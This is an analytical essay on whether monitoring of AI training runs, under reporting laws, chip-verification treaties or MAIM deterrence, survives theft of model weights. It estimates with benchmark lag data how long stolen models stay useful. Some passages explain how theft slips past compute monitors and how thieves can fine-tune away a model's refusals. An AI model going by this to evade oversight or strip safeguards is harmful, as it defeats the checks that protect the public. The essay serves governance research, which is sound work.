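# Does Monitoring of AI Training Runs Still Work After a Model Has Been Stolen, Because Stolen Weights Soon Go Out of Date?

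## What training-run monitoring watches, and the argument that stolen models soon stop mattering

Training-run monitoring is any attempt by a government, an international body or a rival state to detect the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models. Methods include reporting laws, inspections, treaty verification and espionage. But someone who steals a finished model never has to perform the computation, so monitors have nothing to detect. One reply is that this weakness is temporary, because AI models go out of date quickly and a thief who wants something better than the stolen model will have to train it, which monitors can detect. Whether this reply is right depends on how developers make, copy and improve AI models.

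### Weights, training and inference

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are made of many simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips and software can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given date.

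A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, it begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training usually takes less computing than pre-training and a lot of human labour. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. The report adds that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing during inference,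 and less from larger models alone.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart training and inference lie. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak; suppose a training run sustains 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, about 8,000 years on a single chip, and a developer who wants to finish in three months needs some 32,000 chips working together. Now take a finished model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. It fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so two standard eight-chip servers can run a copy. (Serving millions of users takes far more, but a thief may not want millions of users.)

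That difference in scale is the main reason training is the easier of the two activities to watch. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that an operator cannot hide a frontier-scale data centre, because its power consumption and physical footprint are too large to escape grid monitoring and satellite imagery. The chips in a run must also exchange data constantly, which gives developers a strong reason to put them in a few large clusters. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that because chips are physical objects, they are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

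Training may even have a recognisable rhythm in its power use. The chips in a run all compute at once, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because the servers keep adding and dropping users' requests. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that looks for the rhythm at a facility's power meter. From five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, and it mistook ordinary inference for training 1% of the time. These results come from simulated data, though, and other workloads with a regular cycle also set the detector off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power metering alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as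 climate simulation.

Inference is harder to watch because it can happen almost anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that overseeing how people use a model requires knowing about every copy of it. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely, but this works only as long as nobody steals the weights.

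### Who monitors training, and why

Domestic law bases monitoring on thresholds, with extra duties for developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP. Rahman gives the main examples. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP (or above 10^23, if they trained mainly on biological sequence data) and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting requirements on developers who train models above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. The FLOP count is only a crude proxy for danger, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

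Laws like these lean on developers to report themselves. Rival states will not settle for that, and the problem of checking on an unwilling party is the one that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out to solve. Most later work on verified international limits starts from this proposal. Shavit imagines a developer or state that would gladly break the rules, but only if it could still appear compliant. The scheme has three parts:

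- Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors can then check that retraining from the transcript would produce the snapshots they found.
- States track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

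By examining only a random sample of chips, inspectors can learn with high probability whether a forbidden run took place in the past few months. Shavit based the proposal on inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which faced a similar difficulty because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs.

Later proposals add redundancy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, meaning frontier training and mass deployment. Much of the hardware does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre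 computing if they started today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

Monitoring can also rest on threats, without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state which builds AI vastly better than its rivals' endangers those rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project before it is complete. Rivals can spy on the project, tamper covertly with its training runs, attack its cooling or power supply over the network, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. All of this is much easier to do than to defend against, so no state should gamble on a dash for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this situation, though it needs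 careful maintenance.

A threat of sabotage deters only if the threatening state can tell when to carry it out. The state must know that a rival's project exists and be able to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that only serves customers. Espionage provides part of this knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues would add inspections and mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

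### How a theft gets past the monitors

Reporting thresholds, treaty verification and MAIM all focus mainly on large-scale computing at sites that the monitored party controls. When a model is stolen, that computing has already taken place in the victim's data centre, and the thief receives a file.

Under the reporting laws, the duty to report fell on the company that trained the model, and that company may have met it in full. Under a treaty, the thief can account for all its chip-hours, and none went to a forbidden run. Shavit's scheme could in principle detect a stolen model running on a monitored chip, because the chip's snapshots would match no transcript. But Shavit concedes that people may copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, which the scheme doesn't monitor. He treats this as a major challenge beyond the scope of his work, which focuses on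 whether the most dangerous models are created in the first place.

MAIM has the same gap, because observers of the thief's data centres would find no new construction and no suspicious run to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider information security that could withstand a superpower implausible, because it would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. Their example escalation ladder puts the theft of model weights one rung above ordinary espionage. On this view, superpowers should expect to lose weights to each other from time to time, and the priority is to keep the weights from terrorists.

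The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, most of which a thief avoids spending. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, although an attacker capable of stealing them has probably stolen many of the company's research secrets too. A thief who has only the weights has a very good model but lacks the methods used to build it, which would help in building the next one.

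### The obsolescence argument

Defenders of monitoring start from this last fact. They accept that monitoring fails on the day of the theft, but argue that it doesn't fail for long.

1. A theft yields one fixed model.
2. That model is overtaken within months.
3. Going beyond it takes a large training run.
4. Monitors would see that run in time to act.

Conclusion: monitoring regains its hold after a delay.

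Premise 1 is that the owner keeps improving the original model and training successors, and the stolen copy gets none of these improvements.

The word "overtaken" in premise 2 is ambiguous. The thief falls behind the frontier when the victim releases its next model, but may still benefit from the theft if the stolen model is better than the alternatives, such as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *advantage period* is the time during which the stolen model is better than anything else available to the thief. Banerjee makes this comparison when he writes that frontier weights are not worth much extra if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models consistently trail the best public models by six months. A thief who takes the newest public model has an advantage period of six months, after which it could have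 downloaded an equally good model for free. If the thief instead takes an unreleased model that is four months ahead of the public ones, the advantage period is ten months.

Premise 3 rules out ways to get a better model with less compute, such as post-training the stolen one on a modest number of chips. Premise 4 contains two claims, that monitors would detect the run and that they would detect it early enough to respond. If a run lasts three months and monitors need one month to notice and confirm it, two months remain for a protest, an inspection or, under MAIM, sabotage.

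This conclusion limits only how long a theft matters, and leaves open how much damage the thief does before the stolen model goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart count protecting weights against theft among the measures that states must start on early if they want verifiable agreements. If the obsolescence argument is right, a monitoring regime could survive some failures of that protection, but otherwise a single successful break-in might undo the regime.

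The four premises do not deliver the conclusion unaided. They need at least three further assumptions, which are easy to overlook.

**The frontier keeps moving.** A stolen model works as well after five years as on the first day. It becomes obsolete only because other people build better models. If they stop, for instance because an agreement caps the size of training runs, premise 2 loses its support.

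The argument that stolen models soon stop mattering assumes that the thief does not steal again. A thief who steals each new model the victim finishes can stay near the frontier without training one. Banerjee says attackers might get only "one chance", because the victim will tighten its security after a theft, but he would not be surprised if they had many.

The argument assumes that things return to normal once the stolen model no longer gives the thief an advantage. That is true only if the thief can do nothing in the meantime that later monitoring would fail to undo.

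### Two forms of the counterargument

Critics of the argument can raise two objections about the delay before stolen weights go out of date. One is *decisive misuse*. Many harms depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. If a model can help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after a better model appears. The *International AI Safety Report* says that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such safeguards offer little protection once the weights are stolen. A thief can fine-tune away the model's trained refusals, as Banerjee notes, and the filters and account checks on the developer's own service don't apply to a copy that runs elsewhere. The thief could also publish the weights, which Hendrycks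 and colleagues regard as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can take them back. A state might instead use its months of advantage for a cyberattack on another country's infrastructure. In each case, better models and a training run that monitors can see would come too late to prevent the harm.

The other form is *accelerated research*, in which the thief uses the stolen model to do AI research. A model's *research multiplier* is how many times faster that research goes with the model's help. Banerjee considers a hypothetical model that its developer uses only internally and that speeds up AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could apply the same multiplier to its own programme, and Banerjee thinks this would make it dramatically easier to leap ahead. At five times the normal pace, six months yield 30 months' worth of research.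 Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which AI systems carry out the research autonomously and a tenfold speed-up compresses a decade of development into a year.

The two forms challenge different parts of the argument. Decisive misuse can occur even if all four premises are true, because it contradicts only the assumption that nothing irreversible happens during the delay. Accelerated research could undermine the premises themselves. A thief who uses the advantage period to find more efficient training methods may be able to train the successor with a smaller run than premise 3 supposes, and a smaller run is harder for the monitors in premise 4 to detect.

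## How quickly a stolen model falls behind

Premise 2 of the obsolescence argument is that other models overtake the stolen one within months. No one seems to have published measurements of this for a model known to be stolen. But researchers have often measured the capability lag between open-weight or Chinese models and American ones. This lag is the number of months one group of models takes to match the capability of another. It can be used to estimate how quickly a stolen model falls behind, as long as the estimate accounts for what the thief would otherwise be using.

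### Behind whom?

A stolen model quickly falls behind the newest frontier model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts a release from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two leading American developers, every 51 days on average in the current period of AI agents, compared with every 213 days up to 2024. A thief who takes the best public model today will probably be behind within two or three months. That matters to a government that wants to match its rival, but how long the theft gives an advantage depends on what else the thief could use.

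A stolen model is more usefully compared with the best domestic model if the thief is a state with its own AI industry, and with the best open-weight model if the thief is a criminal group or a state without serious AI developers.

For China, these two comparisons give nearly the same result because, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out, almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The results differ when a developer has a model that it has not yet published. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that delay, Z.ai had a better alternative to a stolen model than the rest of the world did.

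### How an index gap becomes months

Most published lags come from an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a single underlying level of capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, then uses a statistical fit to find the values that best predict the observed scores. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if nobody ran them on the same tests.

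A gap on this scale can be expressed in months, as the time since closed models first passed the open model's score. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best closed model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about 6 points higher. Closed models had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so the lag was five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap widened to almost 8 points, but the lag in months hardly changed because it was still measured from the same date in November.

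Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's score on the index itself must be higher, the average lag is six months.

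Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. And the index covers only models with enough public test results, while leading companies do not always release their best models.

Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was slightly lower, with an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three, and a gap of 7 points. The 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months is too small to show a trend. At times the gap closed. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was rated equal to the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. At least by this measure, a thief who stole the best publicly released closed model during those weeks would have gained nothing over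 downloading Llama for free.

### Chinese models and private tests

Epoch's comparison by country gives a longer lag. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. In this comparison, Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other. That rule is stricter than the one behind the 3.5-month lag between open and closed models, which probably explains part of the difference. Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight but American, probably explain another part.

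The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself and includes benchmarks that it does not publish. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method resembles the scoring of school exams. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

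1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these scores to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points on the published scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). The older American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

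In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, however, V4 Pro was about as good as models only two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the gap varies by test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's own private software test, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. For a thief who wants a model to do hard and unfamiliar work, the private tests are probably the better guide.

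The same pattern appeared two months later with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between two of Anthropic's models from that spring. But CAISI, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3 and the newest figures

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it looked for a while as if China's lag behind America in AI might have vanished. Kimi K3 had beaten the best public American models in a test of front-end coding, and the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was a typical reaction. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lag was six to 12 months.

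*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), shows how much the estimated lag depends on the measure used. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. These are ranges because a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models, and the lag can be counted from either model's release date. Kimi K3's ECI of 155.5, for example, lay between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines gives a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI.

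Which estimate of the lag to believe depends on what the model is for. scaling01 prefers the ECI because Artificial Analysis decides by hand how much each benchmark counts, and it gives 58% of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, which companies can most easily train for. A thief who wants help with everyday programming might reasonably use the shorter lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

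*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026. It used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. A lag quoted on a release day is therefore close to the minimum of its cycle.

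That date also tests a forecast made in June. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Raschka uses a different index, but its lag of 93 days is far from zero. Dborin himself doubted the forecast, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

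### The lag in cyber skills

A thief may care more about one skill than about the average, and hacking is the skill that testers have measured best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as a model nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

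AISI warned that this result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026. One of those closed models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Kimi K3 did not repeat the jump. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested whether models could build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

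GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that it can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their claim is roughly consistent with an independent measurement from October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on an Epoch index made only of cyber tests. The lag in cyber skills therefore appears to be somewhat longer than the average across all skills. The lag also appears longer in visual and spatial reasoning, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

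### From the lag to the advantage period

The lag is only one of three quantities that determine how long a theft gives the thief an advantage. In months,

**advantage period = L + H − D**

where

- L is the lag of the thief's best alternative behind the best released model,
- H is the stolen model's lead over released models,
- D is the time the thief needs to bring the stolen model into use.

L and H are added together because released models take H months to reach the stolen model's level, and the thief's alternative reaches it L months after that. H is zero if the stolen model has just been released, and negative if it was released a while ago and is still the best.

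In the table, L comes from the measurements above. H and D are illustrative.

| The thief's best alternative | What the thief takes | L | H | D | Advantage period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, at their average lag | Newest released model | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 months |
| Chinese models, at their average lag | Unreleased model | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 months |
| Open-weight models, at the lag of early 2026 | Newest released model | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 months |
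| Open-weight models, at the lag of early 2026 | Best released model, two months old | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 month |
| Open-weight models, at the lag of 3 December 2026 | Newest released model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 months |

Three months is a plausible value for H, and it could be higher. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They assume that Mythos Preview's training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength. If a state trailed by seven months and stole a model with GPT-4's head start on the day the model's training ended, it would have had 7 + 7 − 1 = 13 months.

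The figure of one month for D is harder to check. CAISI deployed GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and published a full assessment 22 days after the model came out, so a competent organisation that already has chips can be quick. But Z.ai had published instructions and recommended settings. A thief with only the weights would have to write the software that runs them, or steal that too. A larger model also takes more work to deploy. Mythos has ten trillion weights, according to a rumour that scaling01 mentions. At one byte per weight, a single copy would fill the memory of 125 H100 chips, or about 16 standard servers. If D rises to three months, the advantage over open-weight models in the table's third row shrinks from three months to one.

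The larger problem with the formula is that published lags look backward, while the advantage period looks forward. A published lag is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The thief's advantage lasts until the follower reaches the level of the stolen model. These are equal only if the follower and the frontier improve at the same speed. On an index,

- backward lag = gap in points ÷ the frontier's speed,
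- forward lag = gap in points ÷ the follower's speed.

scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot's 13.8. At those speeds, a gap of 8 points is a backward lag of 3.8 months and a forward lag of 7.0 months. The thief content with open-weight models would then have six months instead of three.

Those speeds come from fitting lines to a handful of models, and Anthropic's line is the steepest in the comparison. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's speed drops to 18.1 points a year and the backward lag becomes 5.3 months. A safer approach is to count how long open-weight models took to match particular closed ones, which Cloutier and colleagues did with benchmarks they selected themselves. Kimi K2.6 surpassed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 surpassed GPT-5.2 after six. So a thief who stole either closed model on its release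 day and needed a month to set it up would have had an advantage of four to five months over anyone using open-weight models.

A similar check is possible for an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to it, or to an earlier version, from 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview was within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, by scaling01's estimate. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, more than eight months after 24 February, it scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. A thief who took Mythos Preview on 24 February would therefore have had an advantage of about seven months. The formula gives a similar answer of 6.5 months, with L at 4, H at 3.5 (the time from 24 February to the release of Fable 5) and D at 1. This is a single case and depends on treating two models as equals, so it can't confirm the formula, but it suggests that the formula is about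 right under present conditions.

It also suggests that the forecasts overestimated how long catching up would take. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach the level of Mythos Preview around 23 December and, based on the national trend, expected Chinese models in general to reach it in March 2027. On Raschka's index, Moonshot was at that level seven weeks before the December date, although Artificial Analysis indexes have scored Moonshot more favourably than the ECI has.

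### What would make the period longer or shorter

The advantage period grows if followers cannot keep pace, for example because American companies have far more computing power. Suppose the frontier gains 18 points a year and the followers gain 14. The gap then widens by 4 points a year, and followers need about three and a half months longer to match a newly stolen model than one stolen a year earlier. It isn't clear that the gap is widening. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines for American and Chinese models never cross, but on the Intelligence Index Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to catch up has roughly halved from one era of AI to the next. Their figures fall from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and six over the last two eras, but a fall to six months is well short of half, and three eras are not many to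 draw a trend from.

If American companies hold back their best models, H gets longer, but the published lags don't show this. The best released models stay the same for a while, so open-weight models appear to catch up. scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success. If so, the published lag can look shortest when a thief would gain the most from stealing a model.

Frontier companies may also speed up their own research with AI. A stolen model would then fall behind the victim's newest model sooner, but this doesn't support premise 2, because the other models available to the thief would not catch up with the stolen one any faster. If followers do not speed up as well, the next stolen model will be further ahead of them, and the advantage from stealing it will last longer.

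Copying, by contrast, shortens the time before a stolen model falls behind. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets followers learn from a frontier model as soon as they can use it. Even without distillation, they can see which approaches succeed. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. More developers of strong open-weight models would also shorten this time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major American developer returned to publishing weights in the summer of 2026.

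On present evidence, premise 2 is correct that a stolen model's advantage usually lasts months, typically about three to nine. This assumes that someone keeps building and publishing better models, which an agreement to cap training could prevent.

The less open-weight models lag behind, the less a thief gains by stealing a model. If they were one month behind and the thief needed one month to set up the stolen model, the thief would have no period of advantage and no reason to steal a released model. But a short lag is limited comfort for anyone who hoped that monitoring would keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because it means that everyone else soon gets an equally good model for free.

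A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubles every four months, as scaling01 believes it does for software, the same lag corresponds to tasks 2.1 times as long. This is presumably what thezvi means by writing that the lag has fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". A thief's advantage could therefore last fewer months than before and still be worth as much.

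## What happens to the argument when an agreement caps training

The lags measured so far all come from years in which any company with enough money and chips could train a bigger model than the last one. Some monitoring proposals aim to end that. If they succeed, they also cut off the supply of better models that premise 2 depends on, so the premise conflicts with the purpose of the monitoring.

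This conflict arises under agreements that limit training, but not under reporting laws such as California's SB 53. Those laws let developers train models as large as they like provided they meet certain duties, so stolen models keep going out of date.

### A draft treaty and its limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out such an agreement in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could well cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, potentially for decades. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

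- Up to 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty prohibits training, although the coalition's technical body may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
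- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow to break the main limit.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The draft lets people keep using them. Nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded, but inspectors can hope to prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit.

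The draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, models trained within the limit would keep improving, and monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until even ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous models. The treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that spread a run across unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains allowed.

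The research ban sharpens the conflict with premise 2. If a coalition capped only computing, stolen models would still slowly go out of date as algorithms improved. But the coalition also needs to stop algorithmic progress if its monitoring is to keep working.

### The advantage period under a cap

The advantage period is L + H − D, where L is the lag of the thief's best alternative, H is the stolen model's lead over released models, and D is the time needed to set up the stolen model. A cap mainly affects L, because it determines how long the alternatives take to catch up.

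In an uncapped race, a state whose own models are seven months behind gains six months by stealing the newest released model, if setup takes one month.

Suppose that the stolen model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that soon afterwards everyone accepts a training cap of 10^24 FLOP and an effective ban on research. Nobody may then build an equally capable model, so L has no end and the advantage lasts indefinitely.

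If algorithms keep improving despite the cap, the stolen model still goes out of date. Training it took 100 times as much computing as the cap allows, and each year of progress cuts the computing needed to match it by a factor of three. Permitted models therefore reach its level after log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years, or 50 months. The table also includes smaller models and assumes that every country can use the best permitted techniques.

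| Situation | Computing used for the stolen model | L in months | Advantage period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped race | Any amount | 7 | 6 months |
| Cap on everyone, algorithms frozen | Above 10^24 FLOP | No end | No end |
| Cap on everyone, algorithms three times as efficient each year | 10^25 FLOP | 25 | 24 months |
| Cap on everyone, algorithms three times as efficient each year | 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 49 months |
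| Either cap | At most 10^24 FLOP | At most 7 | At most 6 months |

The figure of 49 months assumes an average rate of progress, but progress is uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same 2024 estimate. Another invention of that size would shorten the 49 months to about 28, while a research ban that halved the pace of progress would stretch L to more than eight years. The coalition's technical body may also lower the cap when it finds that permitted models are getting too capable. The more effectively the regime limits permitted models, the longer the thief's advantage lasts, and it becomes permanent if reductions in the cap exactly offset every improvement.

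The thief's permanent advantage could still be small, because open-weight models that people had already downloaded would also survive the treaty. If those models were four months behind the stolen one when the treaty took effect, the thief would stay ahead by roughly four months' worth of progress. A stolen model no better than the open-weight ones would give the thief no advantage.

A cap that binds only some countries falls between these cases. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A frontier model stolen at the start of a joint pause might then stay ahead of any new model for about two years.

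### Slower development under MAIM

MAIM sets no fixed cap, but its proponents hope that deterrence will give the powers time to develop the most capable AI slowly and together. Stolen weights would then still age, but more slowly. At the rate of 14 index points a year used earlier, followers close an 8-point gap in about seven months. At half that rate they need 14 months, and at 2 points a year, four years.

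MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute, raises doubts about whether deterrence would work as intended. It tests MAIM against seven conditions, including that the deterring state can monitor the red line and carry out its threat. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans, a process he expected to take months and be visible from outside. The essay argues that this process might run too fast for anyone to respond, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Capabilities also grow after training, as developers refine a model and build better software around it, so monitoring the training run isn't enough.

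The essay also reports on exercises in which players acted out a contest over superintelligence. In the exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. These were games, and the author had seen a limited number of them. But if real sabotage worked the same way, it would be the worst outcome for the obsolescence argument, because the thief could still build a successor while the general slowdown kept the stolen model useful for longer.

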